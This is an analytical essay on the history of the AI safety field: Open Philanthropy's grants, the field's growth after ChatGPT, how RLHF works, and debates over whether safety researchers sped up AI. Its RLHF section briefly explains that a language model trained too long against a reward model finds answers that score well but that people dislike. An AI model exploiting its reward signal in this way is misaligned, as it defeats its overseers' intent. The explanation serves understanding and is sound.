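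The staff asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside their circle and had spoken to 25 of them when Karnofsky wrote. They tried especially hard to find critics but met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected. However, a few prominent researchers who might have been highly skeptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the question. The conversations are weak evidence that experts agreed with Karnofsky, and somewhat better evidence that they had not yet looked into the matter. This supports Matthews's later view that he had read too much into computer scientists' silence.

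### Fields that were ready when their moment came

Muehlhauser, who had joined Open Philanthropy by then, looked for lessons in the history of other fields. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) examined how several young fields had grown or failed to grow. He chose them partly because they resembled AI safety as it was in mid-2016.

He studied bioethics most closely. From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised ethical questions that most American doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers began to study them full time, many at research centers that private foundations helped fund. When government commissions and important court cases followed in the 1970s and 1980s, these people were already "the experts", and they had a lasting influence on the law. They also changed how doctors trained. In 1972,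 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did.

Muehlhauser estimated that the foundations and other early funders achieved this with $10–20 million. He thought they had mostly done the obvious things, such as paying for research centers, workshops and visiting scholars, and "got lucky" with the results. He thought bioethics would have grown much more slowly without them, though he was not sure.

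Baker's history of bioethics shows how much bioethicists' influence depended on circumstances. European countries faced the same new medical technologies, but their medical societies had kept their authority over ethics and could negotiate with governments themselves, so bioethicists there remained second-tier authorities. Preparation helped bioethicists much more in America, where the medical profession had left a gap in authority over ethics. AI safety had a similar gap to fill in 2015.

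The rise of neoliberalism follows much the same pattern. Friedrich Hayek persuaded like-minded thinkers and donors to spend decades cultivating academics and journalists instead of pursuing quick political victories. When high inflation and unemployment discredited the dominant economic theory in the 1970s, his allies had an alternative ready. Muehlhauser added that they had a great deal of luck and the support of big business, which stood to gain from their policies. A movement that wants to restrict a profitable technology can expect less business support.

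Two of the fields Muehlhauser studied had stayed small. Advocates of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and of molecular nanotechnology sought popular attention before they had done much science, and they dismissed researchers in neighboring fields, who then worked to keep them out. By a cryonicist's account, which may be biased, biologists who studied the effects of cold asked cryonicists to resign from their professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser was very unsure how much any of this mattered, because the ideas may simply have been too implausible to attract support. But fear of a similar backlash lay behind Karnofsky's caution about the press and his wish to involve leading AI researchers.

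These case studies are the strongest evidence that Open Philanthropy's later position was not just luck. Five years before ChatGPT, its staff had described how an obscure field could prepare for years and gain influence when outside events created demand for it, and they understood that they would not control those events.

The case studies do not show how often such preparation succeeds. Muehlhauser found many of his candidates in lists of philanthropic successes, which are unlikely to include a field that prepared for a moment that never came. If ten fields prepare, only two get their opportunity, and historians write only about those two, the strategy will seem to work every time. Karnofsky had warned about this survivorship bias in 2012.

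Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories* concluded that choosing the right sector is probably a funder's most important decision, and that few of the celebrated foundations had used an especially clever strategy within their sector. If so, Open Philanthropy deserves the most credit for deciding to take up AI risk in 2016, when few large donors wanted to. Many other funders could have copied its methods once they had chosen the field.

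### The grants and their uses by 2023

After contributing to the Future of Life Institute's grants program in 2015, Open Philanthropy supported much of the existing field. Besides its large grants to FHI, it funded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. It also funded MIRI, despite Karnofsky's earlier criticism of it.

Its staff took longer to explain their grants for AI governance, the study and practice of how laws, institutions and norms should guide the technology. *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, which Muehlhauser wrote in 2020, begins with a historical example. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and many people feared that terrorists or hostile states would get some of them. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had paid for a group of experts to study the problem. Carnegie's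 president arranged for the experts to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and they then helped draft a law that funded a program to dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

Muehlhauser offered this only as an example of how much good technology policy can do, but it also shows how hard it is to assign credit. The experts were ready at the right time, but the foundations had not caused the Soviet collapse. The senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan. Nunn said the briefing had an "astounding effect" on him, and it may have made the law better or quicker to pass, but a similar law might have passed without it.

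Muehlhauser was not sure which AI policies to support. Stricter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or might shift development to countries with lower safety standards. He called this uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm "sign uncertainty", and used an example to show how it lowers a grant's expected benefit. If a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected benefit is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If it also has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 40 − 30 = 10 units, and each unit costs $100,000.

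For this reason, many of the grants went to research, training and institutions that could be useful whatever policy later seemed best. The recipients included the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of FHI's governance team, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University that advises American policymakers. After a first grant to the governance center in May 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,537,600 over two years for research and for training people who wanted to enter the field.

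Several of these institutions were active before the surge of attention. In 2020 the Georgetown center was publishing a newsletter on AI policy and detailed research on the supply of computer chips. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy also supported, was running seminars on AI for congressional staff, officials and some members of Congress. The Center for AI Safety, another grantee, organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk. These institutions were better prepared than MIRI or the shrinking FHI for the attention AI risk received in 2023.

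Even so, when Muehlhauser listed research and training that he suspected had improved the chances of a good outcome, he thought that each item had probably helped only slightly and that some might have done harm. Some of the listed work had no connection to Open Philanthropy's money, which suggests that other people would have produced some useful ideas about AI policy without the funder, though probably fewer.

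### How to grade a collection of risky bets

Open Philanthropy called its approach hits-based giving. It was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as success would do enough good to make up for the failures. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million each, and nine achieve nothing while the tenth prevents 5,000 deaths. The funder has spent $2,000 per death prevented. Ten safer grants of the same size that each prevented 300 deaths would have cost about $3,300 per death prevented.

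The approach makes sense for a donor who can afford to lose, but it makes the results easy to misjudge. A supporter can cite any success as the hit that justifies everything else and excuse any failure as one the funder expected, so no result would count against the strategy.

Peter Wildeford, one of the forecasters whose predictions later impressed Matthews, noticed the difficulty early. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), he proposed a study to answer that question and offered $1,500 to have it done. He described hits-based giving as an approach in which 90% of grants have no impact, a claim that is a little stronger than Open Philanthropy's own wording but can be checked.

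By May 2024 Open Philanthropy counted more than 240 grants in its program on AI risk. If each had a 10% chance of being a hit, the expected number of hits would be about 24. Someone who can name five impressive grants has seen roughly what a 2% success rate would produce. Whether five hits are enough depends on how much good they did and what all the grants cost. The real calculation would be harder, because the grants differ enormously in size and many went to the same organizations.

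A fair assessment would have to start from the full list of grants and decide what counts as a hit before looking at the results. One of Muehlhauser's case studies includes a count that is informative because it covers everyone a program supported, including those who did not find academic positions. The program helped economists get law degrees, as part of an effort to bring economics into American law schools, and 16 of the 33 people it supported found academic positions.

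Open Philanthropy could learn more about the effect of its scholarships by comparing recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out, since the two groups would have been similar to begin with. The scholarships made little difference to the size of the field if most of the rejected applicants had also found jobs in AI safety by 2023, but they deserve much more credit if most had gone into other work.

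The assessment would also have to subtract any damage the grants did, since a grant's effect can be both large and harmful. People in the field disagree about whether some of Open Philanthropy's decisions, including its 2017 grant to OpenAI, did more good than harm. Leaving out such cases would make the portfolio look better than it was.

According to *Open Philanthropy*, a wiki page compiled from Alexander's blog, Open Philanthropy compared its staff's predictions about grants with what happened. Their calibration was excellent, meaning that events they considered 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, but their accuracy was only somewhat better than chance. Someone can be well calibrated without knowing much about individual grants, for example by giving every grant the average chance of success. The staff seem to have had a realistic idea of their own uncertainty but a limited ability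 to predict which grants would succeed.

That finding fits the strategy, since a funder that can't tell in advance which grants will succeed has good reason to make many of them. It also means the funder deserves less credit for choosing any particular success.

Open Philanthropy's other important correction was changing its mind about AI between 2012 and 2016. It still moved slowly afterward, partly because it had few staff. In 2016 Karnofsky considered senior staff time scarcer than money. But he reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that the organization had focused on making more grants that year instead of hiring, and that the team had grown little. More staff might have found more people to fund when the field was smallest, although Karnofsky also saw few organizations that were ready for a large grant.

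### Did the field grow faster after ChatGPT?

The number of people working on AI safety is a rough measure of what the early funding achieved. It is a better measure than the amount of money, because funds can sit unused for years, as FHI's did.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the size of the field in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one. It compares the estimate with one he made in 2022.

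| | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Other work, including policy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The growth rates are calculated on the assumption that three years separate the estimates. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the first column roughly shows the field just before the surge of attention.

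The number of people in the field clearly grew faster after ChatGPT. Two estimates alone cannot show whether growth changed pace, but comparing them with 2015 can. Even if nobody had been doing technical research on AI safety in 2015, the field would have added an average of only 43 researchers a year to reach 300 by 2022. After that it added about 100 a year. Policy and other nontechnical work added an average of at most 14 people a year before 2022 and about 133 a year afterward.

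In percentage terms, however, technical research probably grew more slowly after 2022 than before. If it had also grown by 26% a year before 2022, about 60 people would have been doing it in 2015. That is probably too many, since MIRI and FHI each had only about a million dollars a year. If the true number was 20, technical research grew by an average of 47% a year before 2022. A very small field can easily grow by a large percentage, so the slowdown need not mean that anything went wrong.

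The same calculation for nontechnical work gives only two or three people in 2015, but FHI alone sent at least six researchers to the Puerto Rico meeting that year, some of whom worked mainly on philosophy and strategy. Nontechnical work therefore probably grew faster after ChatGPT by either measure, as one would expect if governments and the public had suddenly started asking for advice.

The estimates are approximate because people disagree about who belongs to the field. Readers of the 2022 version of McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* questioned several of his counts. One had heard that well under ten researchers at the Georgetown center focused on safety, and pointed out that the Future of Life Institute did more advocacy and field-building than research. In 2025 another reader named organizations that McAleese had missed. If the true nontechnical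 total in 2022 was 150 instead of 100, it grew by 49% a year over the next three years instead of 71%, which is still faster than the rate for technical research.

The field grew faster after ChatGPT, which suggests that publicity brought in people who would otherwise have come later or not at all. The early grants may still have had a substantial effect, because newcomers needed employers, supervisors and research to build on, which the 400 people already working in 2022 could provide. If there had been only 40 people to train the newcomers, the field might have grown much more slowly, even with the same publicity.

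Steady growth would not have proved that the early funders were responsible, either. AI was improving quickly before ChatGPT, and a student impressed by GPT-3 in 2020 might have taken up safety research without hearing of Open Philanthropy. But some of the people hired in 2023 owed their jobs to grants that funders had approved before ChatGPT came out, so part of the later growth came from earlier funding.

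The field lost one of its richest donors in the same month that ChatGPT appeared. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, and so did his foundation, the Future Fund, which had been giving money to AI safety. The field's growth from 2022 to 2025 reflects both this loss and the public attention that followed ChatGPT, and it might have been larger without the collapse.

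## The early field's part in building the systems that drew attention

People who feared advanced AI helped to fund, found and staff the companies behind ChatGPT and its closest rivals, and some of them developed a method that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. This is a reason not to treat capability progress as luck that the early field had no influence over. If these people made ChatGPT arrive sooner, they share the credit for the attention that followed, and also the blame for a faster race to build more capable systems.

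### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The field's earliest link was to DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Legg had already taken part in LessWrong and given talks about the dangers of AGI. In *The Infinity Machine*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby writes that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to the investor Peter Thiel at an event Thiel hosted with MIRI. Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years, and DeepMind was the first company Yudkowsky had recommended to him. Founders Fund, Thiel's firm, then invested, although Mallaby gives Thiel's partner Luke Nosek more of the credit for that decision. The introduction probably helped DeepMind raise money, but nobody knows how long its founders would have needed to find another backer.

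Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the founders of OpenAI wanted a counterweight. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI include similar exchanges. In cofounder Greg Brockman's notes from 2017, his colleague Ilya Sutskever insists that they must not create AGI before making it act in people's interests, and Musk says he does not want to pave the road to hell with good intentions.

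These messages show that the founders talked about the danger among themselves, so they weren't raising it only for the press. The messages don't show that fear was the main motive. Someone who wanted to run a powerful AI company would also have had good reason to send Altman's email, and some people in the field now read it that way.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on its board. The grant was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but about 23% of the roughly $133 million in donations that TechCrunch later reported OpenAI had received. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $3.75 million and university groups almost $10 million that year. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

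The grant to OpenAI is the clearest case of early strategists paying a company that later sped up AI. It made up 23% of the donations, but OpenAI would not necessarily have been 23% slower without it, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, before OpenAI trained the models that made it famous. The grant may have mattered more as an endorsement, because people who worried about AI could take it as a sign that OpenAI was a reasonable place to work.

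Amodei's work on larger models probably advanced capabilities more than the grant did. Sutskever and Alec Radford were mainly responsible for the first GPT. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) writes that Amodei then pushed for the much larger GPT-2 and GPT-3, arguing in part that safety research needed more capable models. Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, so he saw some of this history himself. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, recalled that his team struggled to make its models follow instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. Safety researchers did not all agree, and Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2.

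Amodei's team also published a paper on scaling laws, equations that predict how a language model improves with more parameters, data and computing power. Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible. He first cited it as proof that Amodei would not hold back even a result that would obviously speed up AI progress, but withdrew that claim after readers told him OpenAI had delayed publication for about six months. Amodei, his sister and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021.

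### How RLHF works

RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is useful because people can often recognize a good answer even when they can't write a rule for producing one.

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text, and usually train it further on good answers that people have written. The model then writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many thousands of these choices, the developers train a separate reward model to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score, *r*, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

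P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 95% if A scores three points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made.

The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People no longer need to read each answer, which makes the method practical on a large scale.

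The reward model is only an imperfect copy of human judgment. If the language model trains against it for too long, it will find answers that score well and that people dislike. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point:

training reward = *r* − *β* × (distance from the starting model)

A larger *β* keeps the model closer to where it began, while a smaller one allows higher scores but increases the risk that the model will exploit the reward model's mistakes.

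Other researchers had already trained simpler systems on human feedback. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg, Jan Leike and two colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that the method worked with modern neural networks, using simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Irving and Leike saw it as a first step toward scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Irving, for example, proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Ngo complains that the move to scalable oversight more or less never happened.

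### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

OpenAI's researchers soon applied RLHF to language models. In one project, they trained a model to summarize text and measured how far they could push it before the summaries got worse. Yudkowsky praised them for anticipating what might break and then testing it. When a reader pointed this out, Ngo said it moved him a little toward seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. Yudkowsky was a leading pessimist and gave his praise before the commercial results were known, so it is better evidence of how good the decision was than anything that happened after ChatGPT.

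The work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions and described in early 2022. OpenAI reported that human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a 2021 project in which John Schulman's team let a language model search the internet. Schulman told colleagues that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him partly for that reason. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web. Another researcher, who was then at OpenAI, remembers telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was weak. Because this objection was available at the time, judging WebGPT harshly on that ground is not outcome bias.

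Safety researchers did similar work at the other two companies. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where most senior scientists expected AGI to come from agents acting in simulated worlds and paid little attention to GPT-2. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis had thought RLHF too easy to work, but later said nobody could build a real chatbot without it. In its first paper, Anthropic described training a general language assistant, the predecessor of Claude, to be helpful, honest and harmless.

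Anthropic could apparently have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. Amodei has said the company held Claude back because it feared speeding up the race. One of Ngo's readers wanted to hear this from someone with less of a stake, but Ngo accepts the account and gives Anthropic credit for the decision.

### Christiano's defense of his work

In a 2023 defense of his work on RLHF, Christiano estimated that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. If he is right, RLHF contributed little to the public's interest or to the investment that followed.

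He also argued that holding RLHF back could have made later progress more dangerous by creating an overhang, a stock of unused potential that somebody could suddenly exploit. If language models seem less useful than they could be, companies spend less on them. When the companies discover their mistake, spending and abilities can rise quickly. Christiano therefore thought it would be significantly better if training a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because the cheaper project would leave far more room for a sudden jump.

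A company that raises its spending from $1 billion to $10 billion can buy ten times as much computing power almost at once. If the price of computing power halves every two years, a company with a constant budget would need between six and seven years to get the same increase.

Christiano's two arguments support each other less than they seem to. If ChatGPT would have had the same effect without RLHF, then RLHF did little to use up the overhang. RLHF could only have used up much of the overhang by speeding up AI progress in the early 2020s. Christiano can fall back on the second argument if the first is wrong, but he cannot count the benefits of both.

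Ngo finds the first argument very suspect and cites the InstructGPT result against it. On his reading, OpenAI had already trained the larger model in that comparison on examples of good answers, so RLHF would have been worth more than a hundredfold increase in size. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that the result probably exaggerates the benefit, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please its raters. Ngo accepted that this could shrink the advantage a great deal. He also points to an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he says had no RLHF and gave fairly unhinged answers. But Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways too. Nobody released the same chatbot with and without RLHF, so nobody can say how much of ChatGPT's popularity came from RLHF.

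Ngo is also suspicious of how Christiano made his case, because the first version didn't mention ChatGPT, even though Christiano had co-written the research showing how much RLHF improved language models. Ngo concludes that he can't trust Christiano to judge his own past work neutrally. Few people understand RLHF as well as Christiano does, but his estimate should be discounted somewhat because he was judging the harm done by his own research.

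Later events have weakened the overhang argument in some respects. Ngo says people in the field used it to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. Altman told Ngo that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the danger from a surplus of chips. Ngo felt deceived when he learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories. Investment in AI made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

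One reader defended a more careful version of the argument. The reader argued that early progress brings dangerous systems sooner, but may also make abilities improve more slowly once systems are nearly dangerous, because less computing power exists by then. Those last months could be the most valuable for research and regulation. Another reader accepted the logic but thought AI would probably reach this stage while companies were increasing their spending on chips most steeply. In that case, the acceleration used up an overhang at almost the worst possible time. A third, who had once found the argument extremely convincing, now doubted that a four-year delay would have made later progress much faster. The price of computing power halves twice in four years, so the same money buys about four times as much, which is less than the tenfold increase in Christiano's example.

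Even if ChatGPT depended on RLHF, others might have developed the method without Christiano and his colleagues. Companies would have had a strong commercial reason to do so, because a chatbot that insults customers or ignores their instructions is hard to sell. How much time the 2017 work saved is therefore a separate question from how much RLHF improved ChatGPT.

### Ngo's charge and the replies

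According to Ngo, the field meant to advance alignment ahead of capabilities but mostly did the reverse. He blames a habit of judging each project by its marginal effect, taking everyone else's behavior as given. A clever person can nearly always describe a future in which the work they want to do helps. For example, researchers argued that language models were a safer path to AGI than systems trained by reinforcement learning. Safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic built larger language models and then trained them by reinforcement learning anyway. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere.

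He thinks people in the field, himself included, made this worse because they were afraid to criticize powerful colleagues in public. He once voted down a post criticizing OpenAI because he was afraid of alienating the company, and he is now horrified that he did.

Ngo concludes that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend should not have great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. He does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world. He now works on agent foundations, the mathematical research that MIRI favored, and thinks Open Philanthropy should have funded MIRI far more generously. He discloses this interest, but it is still a reason to treat his account of which work was worthwhile with some care.

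One critic of Ngo's argument replied that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI systems were weak, so the same effort would produce more progress on capabilities even if everyone reasoned well. Telling people that AGI mattered was also bound to make some of them want to build it. On this view, the result doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because there may have been no available plan with a much better ratio of alignment to capabilities progress.

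Whether the field did the reverse of what it intended also depends on the measure. Suppose that without the field, the world would have had 100 units of progress in capabilities and one in alignment, and that with the field it has 110 and five. Ngo can point out that the field added ten units to capabilities and only four to alignment. Ngo's critics can reply that the world now has one unit of alignment for every 22 of capabilities, instead of one for every 100.

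Readers also disagreed about what to compare the field with. One thought that alignment would be in a worse state at today's level of capabilities if the whole community had never existed. Another agreed, but compared the field with an obvious alternative, in which its members refused to work on capabilities and did safety research outside the companies. The field could have done better than if it had never existed and still have done much worse than it would have under that alternative.

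Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, gave the fullest reply. He said he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, so he should change his own approach if those choices had made things worse. He accepts that alignment research has made AI more profitable and attracted investment. He thinks this is almost unavoidable, because many of the faults that make AI systems bad products are alignment faults. But he also wants the benefits counted. Today's systems mostly refrain from the damage they could do, write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor, and are somewhat useful for tasks with no clear right answer. Marks thinks these benefits are probably due in large part to the decision to build AI from language models.

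Ngo agreed that many things have gone much better than expected, but thought people in the field had mostly been lucky. Even if Marks is right that AI is safer because it grew out of language models, the safety researchers deserve little credit unless they chose language models for that reason and had evidence for it. Ngo remembered colleagues making this argument at the time, which supports Marks's case, but he doubted that it was their real reason, and nobody can check whether it was.

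### Would other companies have built the same systems?

Safety researchers seem too few to have made much difference to AI progress. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the field's roughly 300 technical researchers with the 100,000 or more people researching machine learning. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its scalable alignment team. If safety researchers made up one in 300 researchers, and each contributed as much to capabilities as anyone else, removing them would have delayed five years of progress by about six days.

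That calculation fails if a few people had far more influence than the average researcher, and the history of the three companies suggests they did. Amodei pushed to scale up GPT-3, and Irving's move helped turn DeepMind toward language models. The count of 300 also leaves out people who cared about safety but worked mainly on capabilities, and they caused much of the acceleration.

Other companies did eventually build comparable systems. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* uses an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI to argue that the lead of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic was fragile. In July 2024 Meta's best open model was one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later, Grok 4 from Musk's company xAI matched OpenAI's o3. xAI is weak evidence of what would have happened without the early field, because Musk had helped to found OpenAI. Meta is better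 evidence, because its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had never accepted the field's arguments. But by 2024 Meta had seen ChatGPT succeed and could read much of the research behind it. Without that example and research, Meta might have needed much longer to build a comparable system.

OpenAI was probably not indispensable. Karen Hao argues that the current race to build ever larger models could only have come from OpenAI. Ngo thinks she underrates the falling price of computing power, which would eventually have made large language models cheap enough for others to try. Google's researchers had also invented the transformer, the type of neural network that GPT uses. One of Ngo's readers thought the safety community had brought AI progress forward by two to four years at most, which is a guess but one of the few attempts to put a number on the effect.

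People at each company could reasonably say that another company would have released a chatbot soon. But Ngo observes that the most likely others also employed researchers who said they cared about alignment. Suppose that without OpenAI, Anthropic would have released Claude four months later, and that without any of the three companies, the first popular chatbot would have come from an unconnected company after two years. Then OpenAI alone sped up the first popular chatbot by four months, but the three companies together sped it up by two years. The four months might matter to someone deciding whether to take a job at OpenAI, but someone judging the early field should use the two years, or whatever part of that the field was responsible for.

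The early field's part in building these systems is hard to estimate because the three companies grew only partly out of the field. Amodei was new to AI safety when he became influential, Schulman worked mainly on reinforcement learning, and Sutskever and Radford had started the GPT project. The early strategists contributed an introduction, a grant, an endorsement and many of the ideas that led people such as Christiano to take AGI seriously.

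Some members of the field also chose not to publicize ways to make AI more capable. Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague says that in early 2023 his team saw several easy ways to improve language models, such as giving them room to write notes while they think. The team published nothing about them, and for some years it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A researcher who writes as Janus knew that models reason better when they write out each step, and according to Ngo did not publicize this widely. This was more than a year before the technique became common. Such restraint usually leaves no record, so the field's critics will tend to overestimate how much the field sped AI up. The delay may have been short, however, and someone who urged another group to keep the same discovery quiet now doubts that it made any difference.

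Defenders of Anthropic and DeepMind add that other companies in their place might have cared less about safety. This is plausible, and concern for safety did lead Anthropic to hold back Claude. But that concern did not reliably withstand commercial pressure. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, in June 2024 Anthropic gave up an informal commitment not to release models more capable than its rivals', and in 2026 it backtracked on its written safety policy.

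DeepMind, which had early ties to the field, is another example of why a company should not be judged by its founders' opinions. A former member of its communications and policy staff, who joined in 2018, says the company told researchers to answer questions about existential risk by calling it science-fiction alarmism. Changing this took months of internal argument. The resistance came from middle managers who did not think AGI was near, not from the top.

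### Counting the attention and the acceleration together

ChatGPT drew public attention to AI risk and also sped up the race to build AI. If the early field gets credit for the first effect, it must also take blame for the second, but if ChatGPT was coming anyway, neither effect should count. One of Ngo's readers wrote that people commonly treat the good effects of their actions as counterfactual and the bad ones as inevitable, and called this "a kind of accounting fraud".

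A simple formula shows why this matters. Let *m* be the number of months by which the field brought ChatGPT forward, *b* the benefit of getting public attention a month earlier, and *h* the harm of having a month less to prepare for dangerous AI. Then

net effect = *m* × (*b* − *h*)

If *m* is 12, *b* is 3 and *h* is 4, the field did 12 units of net harm. Arguing that ChatGPT was nearly inevitable can reduce *m* and make the harm smaller, but cannot turn it into a benefit. That would require earlier attention to be worth more than the lost time. Using 12 months for the benefit and zero for the harm gives a gain of 36 units, which is impossible whether *m* is 12 or zero.

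The rule applies only to effects that came through ChatGPT. Researchers trained with Open Philanthropy grants would have been useful to governments whenever the attention came, so a defender can credit the field for their training and still say that ChatGPT was inevitable. The formula is also too simple, because a month of attention in 2023 may not be worth the same as a month in 2027.

Defenders often break the rule. Alexander lists RLHF and the founding of Anthropic among the movement's accomplishments, but doesn't count against it the progress they may have sped up. Another defender, replying to Ngo, told supporters of a pause that they owed a great deal to AI company leaders who spoke openly about extinction. The defender thought that without such people, progress would have continued at Google, Facebook and Nvidia, but more slowly and with less focus. This defender comes closer to consistency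 by admitting some acceleration and basing the benefit on who ran the companies as well as on when ChatGPT appeared. But the defender still treats the slower progress as a minor detail, although lost time is the main harm that supporters of a pause complain about.

Marks does better. He grants that alignment research increased investment in AI and asks whether the benefits were larger, without assuming the answer.

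Critics can break the rule in the other direction. Ngo describes the acceleration in detail but says much less about the public concern that ChatGPT produced. One reader objected that Ngo could not show the strategy had failed without comparing the harm with the benefits. Ngo answered that he does not trust anyone, including himself, to make that comparison, and that his case rests on how badly people reasoned. His answer is consistent, but it means nobody can cite his history as proof that the field did more harm than good.

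In the discussion of Matthews's essay, one critic argued that language models might have prompted public warnings without the safety community, and another participant suggested that the community may have made the race start sooner. Taken together, these points imply that if the community brought language models forward, it also brought forward the warnings people gave after seeing them.

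## Why Hinton, Bengio and other researchers changed their minds

Alexander's claim that effective altruists nurtured AI safety until leading scientists endorsed it relies most on Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT. In 2023 both began to warn that AI might wipe out humanity. Both have explained why they changed their minds, and neither cites the early strategists as the main reason.

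### Hinton and the advantages of digital minds

Hinton knew the case for worrying about AI long before he made it himself. In 2015 he gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting in London where Bostrom also spoke, and the two talked afterward. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hinton said he did not expect anyone to achieve AI before 2070, and thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research, and Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton said that less intelligent things did not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

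That last answer is close to the central argument of *Superintelligence*, but Hinton kept working on neural networks and stayed at Google until 2023. Bostrom had an excellent opportunity to persuade him, but an argument about something Hinton thought was at least 55 years away gave him little reason to change what he was doing.

By May 2023 Hinton thought the danger was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now", as Fortune (2023) reported. He told Ben Lazarus of *The Spectator* that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" before. PaLM, a Google language model, shocked him because it could explain why a joke was funny. He concluded that such models might have a better form of intelligence than humans do.

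The rest of Hinton's explanation is his own reasoning about how computers learn. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports a talk Hinton gave that month. Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. But models such as GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a brain and, by his estimate, know a thousand times as much as any one person. Many copies of a model, running on different computers, can also immediately share what each one learns.

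Bengio credits Hinton with the argument that knowledge can be copied between computers much faster than people can share it. People have to pass on what they know by talking, at a rate Bengio puts at 39 bits per second. At that rate, reciting a model's trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take about 13,000 years, while a fast network connection could copy them in half an hour.

Hinton gave a slightly different account in a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He said that ChatGPT changed things for the general public, but that his own turning point was realizing how far superior digital intelligence was. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* gives both reasons. The two accounts are compatible, since the new models probably made him take the comparison with the brain more seriously.

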